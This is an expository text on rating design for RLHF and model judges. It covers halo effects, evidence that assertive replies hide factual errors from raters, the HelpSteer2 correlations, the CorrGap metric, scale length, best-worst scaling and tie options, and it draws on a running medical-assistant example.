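Thorndike (1920) described the problem in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, after a study of employees at two large industrial companies. Estimates of a man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability correlated very highly, and all to about the same degree. He concluded that the raters thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling influenced every score. The similarity of the correlations supports this, because real abilities would probably correlate unevenly, with technical skill closer to intelligence than to reliability.

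In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two versions of a filmed interview with a lecturer who spoke English with a foreign accent. He behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. The students generally didn't think their liking for him had affected these ratings, so asking raters whether they are biased is unlikely to reveal the bias.

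In a 1981 review, the psychologist William Cooper distinguished true halo, a real relationship between the qualities, from illusory halo, a measurement error that the rater introduces.

### Why a high correlation proves little

Suppose accuracy and friendliness each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of $\rho$. A rater's general impression of a reply adds the same amount to both scores and has variance $h$. Each score also has random error with variance $e$. If the impression is unrelated to the true qualities, the correlation between the two scores is

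$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho + h}{1 + h + e}$$

With $e$ at 0.5, very different situations produce the same result:

| True correlation | Variance of the general impression | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

A team that sees only the observed correlation of 0.40 can't tell whether a halo effect accounts for all of it or none of it. The observed correlation can even be lower than the true one when raters do have a halo effect. With a true correlation of 0.6 and an impression variance of 0.1, the formula gives 0.44, because random error lowers the correlation more than the impression raises it. Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990) point out in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* that several studies found true correlations higher than the observed ones.

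The same ambiguity affects checks of model judges. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, used 140 essays, most of them by learners of English, with human scores for ten aspects such as accuracy and logicality. Language models asked only for an overall score gave scores that correlated strongly with the human scores for individual aspects. A judge's accuracy scores could therefore correlate well with human ones even if the judge had not assessed accuracy.

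Bannò and colleagues propose looking instead at each writer's profile, meaning the aspects on which the writer does better or worse than their own average. An overall impression raises or lowers all of a writer's scores together, so it doesn't change which aspects are above or below that average. By this measure, models were better than a single human rater at finding a writer's relative weaknesses but worse at finding relative strengths.

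### What the HelpSteer2 correlations show

For the more than 21,000 replies in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report how strongly each of the other four attributes correlates with helpfulness. They give the same figures for HelpSteer, an earlier dataset built on similar guidelines:

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
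|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The annotators clearly didn't give every attribute the same score, since complexity and verbosity are almost unrelated to helpfulness. But correctness has a 0.94 correlation with helpfulness, so it adds very little information to the helpfulness score.

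Much of that overlap comes from the definitions. The guidelines call helpfulness an "overall quality rating", and a reply gets full marks for correctness only if it includes every necessary detail. A reply that omits half of what the user asked for should therefore lose points on both, even without a halo effect.

A rough calculation suggests there may also be some halo effect. If the agreement statistic, about 0.79 for both attributes, approximates the reliability of one annotator's score, the average of three annotators' scores has a reliability of about 0.92. Random errors that were unrelated between the two attributes would then limit their correlation to about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The observed correlation is slightly higher, at 0.94. One explanation is that the errors are related, as they would be if an annotator who overrated a reply's helpfulness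 also overrated its correctness. But the margin is tiny, the agreement statistic only approximates reliability, and filtering the annotations had raised that statistic.

The low correlations are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues take the drop for verbosity, from 0.26 to 0.06, as a sign that length influenced annotators less. But the replies had also changed, and were three times as long on average. The correlation could also be low if annotators marked down both replies that were too short and replies that were too long, since the two effects would cancel out. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little variation for any other score to correlate with.

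We also can't infer much about how the other attributes relate to one another from their correlations with helpfulness. Helpfulness correlates at 0.94 with correctness and 0.50 with coherence, so the correlation between correctness and coherence could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.76.

### Changing one quality and leaving the other alone

The editing experiment proposed for caution and directness can also measure a halo effect. If the medical team makes a reply friendlier without changing its facts, and this raises its friendliness score by 2 points and its accuracy score by 0.5, each point of perceived friendliness adds about a quarter of a point to perceived accuracy. A true correlation between the two qualities can't explain the higher accuracy score, because the reply's accuracy hasn't changed.

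Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether one flaw in a reply affects how people rate its other qualities. Crowdworkers saw a request and two replies, and marked whether each reply contained any of ten kinds of error. In some pairs, one of the replies had been written for a different request. Such a reply is irrelevant, but it should be no more likely to contain false statements or to contradict itself. Crowdworkers still reported both of these errors more often in the irrelevant replies.

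Workers made this mistake despite instructions to judge each criterion separately. The instructions included the example of a correct but irrelevant reply, which should still pass on factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of a reply and then let it influence how they judge each kind of error.

### Assertive replies and missed errors

Real replies differ in many ways at once, so Hosking and colleagues also deliberately varied style. They gave five language models the same requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with or without a hidden instruction. The instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to be authoritative and persuasive, to use short, simple words, or to use long, technical ones.

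One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 replies from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Changing the style might change how many errors a reply actually contains, so the researchers themselves checked a subset of the replies for errors.

| Hidden instruction | Perceived assertiveness | Overall quality | Replies with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Replies with factual errors, according to the researchers |
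|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 2.83 | 2.95 | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 3.58 | 3.75 | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 3.73 | 3.84 | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 3.12 | 3.25 | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 3.77 | 3.86 | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors under every instruction, and the shortfall was larger when replies sounded authoritative. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for uncertain replies, but at less than a tenth of it for authoritative ones. An authoritative tone also widened the gap for replies that misrepresented something in the request. The crowdworkers' rate fell from 8.5 per cent for uncertain versions to 2.6 per cent for authoritative ones, while the researchers' rate rose from 14.6 to 19.3 per cent.

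Complexity had a weaker effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex replies, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones.

The error rates exclude replies in which the model refused to answer. The uncertain instruction raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, so the remaining replies may not be typical. Uncertain replies also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, which may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them.

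The researchers' percentages correspond to only about 50 to 60 replies per instruction, so the rise from 20.3 to 24.6 per cent is the difference between 12 replies and 14. That difference is too small to conclude that authoritative replies contain more errors. There is stronger evidence that crowdworkers reported fewer errors as replies became more assertive, even though the independent check showed no sign that those replies contained fewer.

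The instruction to sound authoritative was also rather weak, raising perceived assertiveness by only 0.15 points, slightly less than the request for complex language did. Most of the contrast comes from the uncertain replies, so the experiment is better evidence that raters mark down hesitation than that they reward extra confidence. The penalty for hesitation is the more worrying of the two for the medical team, because a reply that honestly says "I'm not sure" about a drug interaction could lose points for accuracy.

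An overall score doesn't avoid the problem. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score that a separate group gave. A refusal lowered it by 0.95 points on the five-point scale, a factual error by 0.35 and a misrepresentation of the request by 0.21. The estimate for factual errors covers only those that crowdworkers noticed, so the true effect may be even smaller.

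If raters like assertive replies, training on their judgements could make an assistant more assertive. Overall quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68 in this data. Hosking and colleagues also compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with other models, including two of Cohere's Command models. At the same quality score, Llama 2 was more assertive than the others, and it changed its style more when instructed to.

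The researchers call this preliminary evidence, and it is fairly weak. The models differ in size, data and developer as well as in training method, and nobody measured the same model before and after RLHF. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, whose larger Command model was found to be the least assertive for its quality. The comparison does show that models with similar quality scores can differ in how assertive they are.

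### Looking at what a rater model leaves over

A team with no rewritten replies and no expert can still look for a halo effect in its ordinary ratings. It fits a model that predicts each score from the overall quality of the response, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of scoring well on that particular scale. The difference between the actual score and the prediction is called a residual:

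$$e_{ijk} = R_{ijk} - (\text{quality}_j + \text{leniency}_i + \text{ease}_k)$$

Here *i* is the rater, *j* the response and *k* the scale. Suppose the model predicts that a rater will give one response a 3 for accuracy and a 4 for friendliness, and the rater gives a 4 and a 5. Both residuals are +1. If both are −1 for the same rater on another response, and they keep rising and falling together across responses, the rater probably forms an overall opinion of each response and lets it affect every score.

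*LLM Judges as Raters* used this method to test whether model judges have a stronger halo effect than trained people, in a comparison registered before any data were collected. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies, and their residuals correlated at 0.26 on average. The human figure was 0.15, averaged over two sets of English-language school essays, each scored on several traits by two trained raters. The models exceeded the human figure by slightly more than the 0.10 margin set in advance, which suggested that they had a stronger halo effect.

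The models and the people had scored different essays on different scales, though, so the author had the models score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters. He then fitted one rater model to everybody's scores, separately for each set:

| Comparison | Residual correlation, human raters | Residual correlation, model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and scales | 0.00–0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other | 0.15–0.49 |
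| Same essays and scales, first English set | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) |
| Same essays and scales, second English set | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) |

This time the human raters appeared to have the stronger halo effect. No model showed a stronger one than the more halo-prone of the two raters on either set. The author ran this check only after seeing the first result, in response to a reviewer's criticism, and he regards the question as open until someone registers and repeats the comparison on matched essays.

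The same human scores gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 when the rater model included only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it included the language models too. This is probably because the rater model estimates each essay's quality from all the scores it is given. With eleven language models and two people, the estimate mostly reflects the language models' scores. If a human rater thinks an essay is better than those scores indicate, all of that rater's residuals for the essay are positive, even if the rater is right and has judged each trait separately. With only the two human raters, the estimate follows their scores closely, so an impression they share can become part of the estimate instead of appearing in the residuals.

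Residual correlations are therefore best for comparing the halo effect between raters within one model, fitted to one set of responses. Figures from different projects can't be compared.

### Using responses whose qualities come apart

A halo effect distorts scores most when a response is good in one way and bad in another. A rater who lets an overall impression colour the accuracy score will still give about a 3 for accuracy to a reply that deserves a 3 for everything. But they will overrate the accuracy of a reply that deserves a 3 for accuracy and a 5 for everything else.

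Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, build a measure called CorrGap on this idea. It needs human scores on several qualities, which it treats as the truth, and works as follows for a model judge's accuracy scores:

1. Convert the human scores to percentiles, so that qualities with different distributions are comparable.
2. For each text, find the gap between its accuracy percentile and the average of its percentiles on the other qualities.
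3. Take all the texts with the same human accuracy score and split them in half, into those with small gaps and those with large gaps. Repeat this for every accuracy score, so that both halves contain the same mix of scores.
4. Correlate the judge's accuracy scores with the human ones in each half. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations.

The difference should be close to zero for a judge that ignores the other qualities. As a test, Li and Chaturvedi applied the measure to FactScore, a method that breaks a summary into single claims and checks each one against the source document. Its correlations differed by about 0.05 to 0.06, which chance could explain. When the same language models wrote a short analysis and then gave a score, the difference was 0.12 to 0.22.

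They then tested ten language models on summaries, conversations and stories. Every combination of model and scoring method had a statistically significant gap on at least one quality, and the averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.22. Larger models generally agreed better with people but didn't reliably have smaller gaps, so choosing the judge with the highest correlation won't necessarily solve the problem.

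CorrGap depends on the quality of the human scores. A large gap between the accuracy score and the other scores may mean that the human accuracy score was wrong, which would lower the correlation for any judge. Li and Chaturvedi's finding that human annotators agreed to a similar degree in both halves counts against this explanation, as does FactScore's small CorrGap. But the annotators would still agree if assertive summaries misled them all, and a judge misled in the same way would look accurate.

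### Separate screens, separate raters

The most obvious remedy is to ask about each quality separately. If the same person answers on separate screens, their opinion of the reply can still affect every score. Having different people rate each quality stops one person's impression from linking the scores. Neither method prevents a tone that impresses everyone from raising the accuracy scores. A confident tone did this in the study by Hosking and colleagues, even though separate groups rated assertiveness and errors.

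Results for model judges are mixed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, scoring each competency in a separate request cut the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Li and Chaturvedi compared separate and joint scoring by CorrGap and found no consistent advantage for either. Joint scoring was clearly worse for one model (a CorrGap of 0.21, against 0.16 for separate scoring), slightly worse for another and slightly better for a third. Residual correlation and CorrGap measure different things. Separate requests can remove an impression that varies from run to run, which would show up in the residuals, without removing the model's habit of marking down a summary's relevance because its prose is clumsy.

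Using different raters for each quality requires more reading. Suppose the medical team has 1,000 replies, four qualities and three raters per score, and that a rater takes 60 seconds to read a reply and 10 seconds to answer each question. If each rater scores all four qualities at once, the work takes about 83 hours. With different raters for each quality, it takes about 233 hours, because raters read each reply twelve times in total instead of three. A model judge that scores each quality separately needs four requests per reply instead of one.

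A cheaper compromise is to have separate raters only for the qualities that matter most to the decision. The team could have pharmacists rate accuracy and leave the other three qualities to the general raters. It could also use separate raters for a random tenth of the replies and compare the correlations between qualities with those from the combined form, to see whether separation is worth paying for.

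Safe RLHF, a method from researchers at Peking University, applies this approach to comparisons. Crowdworkers judge which of two replies is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmless. They agreed with each other more often on each of these questions than on a single overall preference. The related PKU-SafeRLHF dataset contains both kinds of judgement.

That is a good reason to split the question, since people who have to weigh help against harm themselves will weigh them differently. But workers who share an impression also agree, so their agreement isn't evidence that the halo effect has gone. The team pays for two judgements per pair instead of one, and the decision about how much risk to accept for more helpfulness moves from the raters to the developers, which at least makes it visible.

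### Definitions and instructions

Telling raters to judge each quality independently is easy but seems to achieve little. The crowdworkers in the mismatched-reply test were told to do this and still marked irrelevant replies as false. The instruction doesn't help model judges either. When Li and Chaturvedi told three models not to let other qualities influence a score, CorrGap rose slightly for two and fell slightly for the third.

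Anchored definitions give raters more guidance by describing what a reply must be like to earn each score. In HelpSteer2, a 4 for correctness means that nothing is missing or misleading, and a 2 means a mixture of correct and incorrect information. The guidelines also include examples of replies that score differently on different qualities. One reply, which blames eczema on a tainted soul and recommends spiritual guidance, gets 0 for correctness but 3 out of 4 for coherence because it is clear even though it is wrong. The guidelines also state that an incorrect answer can still be succinct.

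Examples like these probably do more than a general warning, but Wang and colleagues didn't test their effect separately from that of filtering annotations. Agreement on coherence rose from 0.17 to 0.43, still well below the 0.79 for correctness, so even long definitions don't make every quality equally easy to judge. Long definitions also take time to write and learn, and they need revising each time raters find another ambiguous case.

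Definitions can create overlap as well. If the medical team defines accuracy as "correct and complete" and caution as "mentions all relevant risks", a reply that omits blood pressure will lose points on both. The team should decide which score an omission should lower. For each pair of qualities it cares about, it should also give raters an example of a reply that is high on one and low on the other.

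### The order of the questions

Asking about specific qualities first may influence the overall score, though it seems a sensible way to keep a general verdict from coming to mind too early. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, workers who marked errors and then gave an overall score produced scores that correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the scores of people who had never seen the list of errors. The researchers attribute this to priming, meaning that the list made workers think about those errors when they judged the whole reply.

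Another possible explanation is that the primed scores came from the same people who had marked the errors, while the other scores came from different people. A worker who disliked a reply could have found more errors in it and also given it a low overall score, whatever order the questions came in. To separate the two explanations, a team would have to ask the same questions in both orders, assigned at random.

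In the essay dataset that Bannò and colleagues used, raters instead gave the overall score first. This keeps the list of qualities from influencing the overall score, but raters may then try to justify that score when they rate the individual qualities. Neither study shows which order produces more accurate scores for those qualities.

Randomising the order of the questions for each rater is the safest choice for now. It takes no extra working time, stops any one quality from always coming first, and lets the team measure the effect of order. It does add some noise, since two raters who see the questions in different orders may score the same reply differently. If the team wants an overall score that reflects how users would react, separate raters should give it without seeing the other questions. Hosking and colleagues paid workers £0.30 to score a pair of replies overall and £0.60 to check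 it for errors, so adding these raters can be relatively cheap.

### Evidence before the score

Raters may rely on tone because it is easier to judge than facts. A form can make this harder by requiring raters to identify the sentence that contains an error, cite a source that contradicts it, or tick a box for a particular fault before they can give a score. HelpSteer2's form has boxes for incorrect, irrelevant and missing information, and lets raters say they are unsure of their correctness score.

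Asking raters to check facts isn't enough. Hosking and colleagues told the workers who looked for errors to use Wikipedia or Google, but those workers still reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. Requiring a link would at least show whether a rater had looked. No experiment here tests that requirement with human raters, and it could introduce another bias. If only low scores require evidence, a rater in a hurry will give a high one, so high and low scores should require the same amount of work.

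Li and Chaturvedi tested a method called DimCheck on model judges. The judge first writes an analysis of the text. A model then removes any evidence that belongs to another quality, such as a remark about clumsy sentences in an assessment of relevance, and the judge scores the text again from what is left. Average CorrGap fell by about 0.02 for each of three models, from 0.16–0.18 to 0.14–0.16. Agreement with human scores hardly changed. The improvement was consistent but small, and the method requires an extra editing step for every other quality on the form.

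Li and Chaturvedi also tried replacing each score with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. This lowered CorrGap for summaries with all three models, but raised it for conversations. A checklist can therefore still be subject to the halo effect, perhaps because "Is the reply engaging?" is easier to answer from an overall impression than "Does the reply name a drug that the source doesn't mention?"

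The medical team has an advantage here because many of its questions have answers that a rater can point to. For accuracy, the form could ask the pharmacist to copy out each claim about a drug and mark it true, false or unverifiable before giving a score. This might double the time for each reply, so it makes sense to reserve it for accuracy. Because friendliness is itself a first impression, raters can score it right after reading the reply.

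## Choosing the number of options, their labels and the treatment of ties

Once the medical team has a separate question for each quality, it has to decide how many answers each question should offer. Raters who see a difference between two replies can't record it if there are too few options, but too many options lead them to record differences they can't really see, such as the one between caution scores of 71 and 72.

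### What a short scale discards

Suppose a rater scores three replies for caution on a scale from 1 to 100 and gives them 35, 64 and 68. The team then cuts the scale to three options: low (1–33), medium (34–66) and high (67–100). The replies at 35 and 64 both become "medium", so a 29-point difference disappears. The replies at 64 and 68 end up in different options, so a 4-point difference that may be only a slip now looks real.

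We can estimate the average loss. If judgements are spread evenly within an option that is $w$ points wide, replacing each one with the middle of the option adds an error with a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{12}$. Suppose the rater's own scores for the same reply also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the two errors are unrelated, the total is $\sqrt{10^2 + w^2/12}$:

| Number of options | Error from rounding | Total error |
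|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6 points | 13.9 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 11.5 points |
| 7 | 4.1 points | 10.8 points |
| 11 | 2.6 points | 10.3 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 10.0 points |

Going from three options to five removes more error than going from five to 100. More precise raters gain more from a long scale. If their own scores varied by only 3 points, the total error would fall from 5.1 points with seven options to 4.0 with eleven.

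Extra options never do harm in this calculation, because the rater's noise is present regardless of the number of options. In practice they can, because raters spend time on choices that don't matter and develop different habits, such as using only multiples of ten. This may be why experiments with people haven't identified a best number of options. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviews studies in which more points improved a scale's internal consistency and others in which very fine scales reduced it.

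Raters sometimes use mostly the ends of a scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), experts scored peer reviewers' questions about scientific papers from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding. More than 85 per cent of the scores were 1 or 5, and the researchers switched to yes-or-no answers. That was reasonable if the questions really fell into two groups. But raters also avoid the middle of a scale when it doesn't define a 2 or a 4, so it is worth defining those options before removing them.

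### Words, numbers and sliders

Verbal labels explain what each option means, but the steps between them may be uneven. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the distance from "slightly negative" to "moderately negative" may not equal the distance from "moderately negative" to "strongly negative". Numbered options look evenly spaced, but each rater has to decide what a 4 means.

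It is also hard to find a distinct label for every point on a long scale. For their scales of political leaning, Jo and colleagues had five labels for five points, but only seven for 11 points and nine for 21. When several numbers share a label, it doesn't help raters choose between them. A team that wants a long scale can give examples instead. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, provided example words for the two ends and the middle of a nine-point scale. The medical team could do the same with three sample replies.

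A slider avoids fixed steps, but raters may not move its handle far enough from where it starts. A visual analogue scale has no handle, and raters click on an empty line instead. Han and colleagues compared both with seven worded options. They used 100 Amazon product reviews and, for each version of the form, collected ten ratings of how positive or negative each review was. They also tested two-part versions, which had separate scales for negative and positive feelings and a box for neutral reviews.

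| Form | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of an average of ten | Correlation with the reviewer's star rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale, worded options | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.881 |
| One scale, slider | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.881 |
| One scale, empty line | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.877 |
| Two parts, worded options | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.828 |
| Two parts, slider | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.872 |
| Two parts, empty line | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.879 |

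The single slider and the single worded scale were equally reliable, and the slider was the fastest of the six forms. The empty line, which should have less bias, was less reliable for single ratings, but the difference was nearly gone once ratings were averaged. A team that uses a slider can guard against bias from the handle's starting position by recording whether the rater moved the handle and treating an unmoved handle as a missing answer.

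The poor result for the two-part forms isn't a reason to merge caution and directness into one scale, because they are separate qualities, while a reviewer's feeling about a product is a single quality.

### Choosing the best and worst of four

Best–worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in 1991, replaces the score with two choices. The rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the one with the most of a quality and the one with the least. If the rater sees replies A, B, C and D and calls A the most cautious and D the least, then A is more cautious than B, C and D, and B and C are more cautious than D. The two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

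A simple count turns the choices into scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most} - \text{times chosen as least}}{\text{times shown}}$$

If a reply appears in eight sets, and raters choose it as the most cautious five times and the least cautious once, its score is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1. A reply's score depends on the other replies in its sets, so each reply should appear in several sets with different replies. As with comparisons of two replies, the scores measure only how cautious replies are relative to each other.

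Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with a rating scale by having crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For the rating scale, 20 workers scored each term from −4 to 4. For best–worst scaling, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms. Both methods therefore had the same number of annotations, about 64,000. They split each method's annotations at random into two halves, ranked the terms from each half, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale.

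The gap was much wider for phrases that are hard to place on a scale. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. Workers were also inconsistent with themselves on the rating scale. When they rated 180 terms again, minutes or days later, they changed 37 per cent of their scores, by an average of 1.27 points.

Best–worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with three annotations per term, while the rating scale needed ten. However, each best–worst annotation covers four terms and each rating covers only one, so workers read twelve terms for every ten on the rating scale. This hardly matters for single words, which take little time to read. For 200-word medical replies, reading is most of the work, and the saving could disappear. Han and colleagues cite a study in which best–worst scaling took about 4.5 times as long as assigning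 each item to a category.

Another difficulty with using best-worst scaling for RLHF is that the replies in a set should answer the same question. If each reply is to appear in several sets of four, the team needs more than four replies per question. A team with only four could ask raters to rank the middle two as well. This produces a full ranking, like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, and takes little extra effort once the rater has read all four replies.

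### Why the experiments disagree

*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) favoured a different format for judging chat replies. Workers judged replies that three models had written in 50 conversations from Reddit, with 40 workers using each of four formats. The first group used a six-point scale. The second scored replies from 0 to 999 relative to a human-written reply, whose value was fixed at 100. The third did the same, but a formula set the value of the human reply for each conversation. The fourth ranked the replies from best to worst, which the researchers treated as a form of best–worst scaling.

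| Format | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.59 | 0.77 | 33 minutes |
| Score relative to 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 42.8 minutes |
| Score relative to a calculated value | 0.83 | 0.81 | 43 minutes |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 | 32.5 minutes |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales are more reliable, but they didn't test an ordinary slider. Everyone who used a continuous scale also saw a reference reply with a value attached, which gave raters a common unit. Raters using the six-point scale had no such unit, so differences in their leniency lowered its measured reliability. On a version of the agreement statistic that ignores leniency, the six-point scale scored 0.75 and 0.83, as good as ranking or slightly better.

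The reference value may also have produced some of the high agreement by biasing all the raters in the same way. Readability and coherence scores correlated at 0.79 when the reference was 100, at 0.50 with ranking and at 0.10 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that raters anchored on the reference value for both questions.

Han and colleagues disagree with Kiritchenko and Mohammad over whether the extra reliability of best–worst scaling is worth the price. Han's team accepted the method as the standard and built a version for large collections. After each round of choices, it sorts the items into top, middle and bottom groups, then repeats the process within each group. Three rounds put 4,000 reviews into 27 ordered groups. Slider scores produced a similar order much more cheaply, so the team recommends the slider for large projects.

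Differences between the tasks probably explain the rest of the conflict. Isolated words are quick to read but hard to score alone, so seeing four together helps. A product review usually has a clear direction, which a rater can judge without seeing another review. The readability of a chat reply has no natural unit, so agreement rose when the form supplied one. The slider results also varied with the task. The correlation between annotators was only about 0.3 when Han and colleagues used their slider for chat replies, compared with a reliability of 0.74 for product reviews.

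No single experiment varied both the task and the format, and the studies also used different workers and statistics, so this explanation is a guess that fits the results. Still, it suggests that the medical team shouldn't copy a format just because it worked best for rating sentiment. Medical replies are long, and caution has no natural unit. Five or seven options labelled in words, with a sample reply for at least the ends and the middle, would give raters a reference without asking them to read four replies at a time.

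### Scales for model judges

If model judges will score some of the replies, the team also needs a scale that people and models use in the same way. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items came from six tests, including the chat conversations of MT-Bench. The researchers then measured how closely the students' average scores agreed with the models' averages:

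| Scale | Agreement, all items | Agreement, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues favour the scale from 0 to 5, but their result isn't evidence for having few options. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment compared numerical ranges rather than the number of options. A preference for short scales wouldn't explain the results either, since 0 to 100 came a close second and 0 to 10 came last. On MT-Bench, the test most like ordinary chat, 0 to 10 came first, but that ranking is weak evidence because it rests on only 25 items.

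Jo and colleagues varied the scale more systematically, but only with models as raters. Five models scored 11,700 texts for sentiment, political leaning or toxicity on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and did or didn't include negative numbers. They converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one feature. On average, changing one feature moved a text's score by about 0.10 and moved about 20 per cent of texts into a different third of the range.

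Some of this is rounding, since a text that gets 0.75 when decimals are allowed has to move to 0.5 or 1 on a three-point scale. Models can also score the same text differently when asked again, so some texts might have moved even without a change of scale. But neither rounding nor this variation explains the toxicity scores. With decimals allowed, models put 47 to 52 per cent of comments in the most toxic third when the scale included negative numbers, and 12 to 22 per cent when it didn't. They seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the middle of the scale. Adding a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

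The best number of points also depended on the labels the scores were compared with. For sentiment, three-point scales of whole numbers agreed least with human labels (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90, while other scales reached up to 0.95). For political leaning, the same scales did best, and an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 fell from 0.58 with three points to 0.48 with 21. The sentiment labels were averages of many people's ratings, which a fine scale can follow more closely. The political labels were left, centre or right, and they described the news outlet instead of the individual sentence.

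A team should therefore give people and model judges the same scale, and shouldn't compare scores from different scales even after converting them to one range. Jo and colleagues also recommend checking whether a main finding holds on a second scale. If the medical team finds that a new assistant scores as more cautious on a five-point scale but not on an eleven-point one, the difference depends too much on the choice of scale to act on.

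### What "slightly better" is worth

Comparisons can also have more than two options. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose between "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". The ten people in the three-day retest repeated 34 of their 46 "much better" choices (73.9 per cent) and 17 of their 29 "slightly better" choices (58.6 per cent).

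The test was very small, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 60 to 84 per cent for "much better" and 41 to 74 per cent for "slightly better". Even if the two rates were equal, a gap of this size would appear by chance roughly one time in six. The real uncertainty is larger because the same ten people gave all the answers.

The lower rate is slightly better than it looks, because participants could also change their answer to "about the same". In the study's main data, 18 per cent of judgements were ties. Someone who answered at random but chose ties that often would pick the original reply only 41 per cent of the time.

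With a larger sample, a team could use such a test to estimate how much each option is worth. Leaving ties aside, we can work backwards from the repeat rate, $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, to the probability $p$ of picking the reply on each occasion, and then use the Bradley–Terry formula to find the gap in hidden scores:

| First answer | Repeat rate | Implied $p$ | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 58.6% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
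| Much better | 73.9% | 0.85 | 1.70 |

On these figures, "much better" represents a gap about twice as large as "slightly better" does. This ratio only illustrates the method, because the interval for "slightly better" includes 50 per cent, which would mean no gap. To estimate a repeat rate of about 59 per cent to within 5 points, the team would need around 370 repeated comparisons.

Because of the low repeat rate, the researchers tested their models only on clear preferences, which made up 291 of the 673 judgements that had a winner. Clear preferences make a cleaner test, but accuracy on them doesn't measure how well a model handles close pairs. Reporting the results for slight preferences separately is better than leaving them out. How to use the strength of a preference in training is a separate decision.

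Raters may also differ in how often they choose "much better". If one rater chooses it for 80 per cent of pairs and another for 20 per cent, and both see similar replies, the labels reflect the raters' habits as much as the replies. The team could define the options by how the difference between two replies affects the user. "Much better" might mean that the difference could change what the user does, and "slightly better" that it affects only how pleasant the reply is to read.

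### Ties, forced choices and two bad replies

Many forms leave out the tie option so that raters have to choose. Raters can easily use a tie to avoid reading carefully, and forced choices can reveal weak preferences if enough people vote. Suppose 55 per cent of raters would pick reply A if they had to choose. A thousand forced votes would show this preference clearly, but a tie option could hide it if most raters chose a tie instead.

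Most training data has only one or a few votes per pair, so a forced choice between equal replies is recorded as a win even though it is random. The error can be worse than random if raters pick the longer reply or the one on the left, because those habits add a shared bias. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, nearly one judgement in five was a tie even though the researchers had selected pairs of replies that differed substantially. It therefore makes sense to allow ties when few people judge each pair, and to force a choice only when many do and the replies appear in random order.

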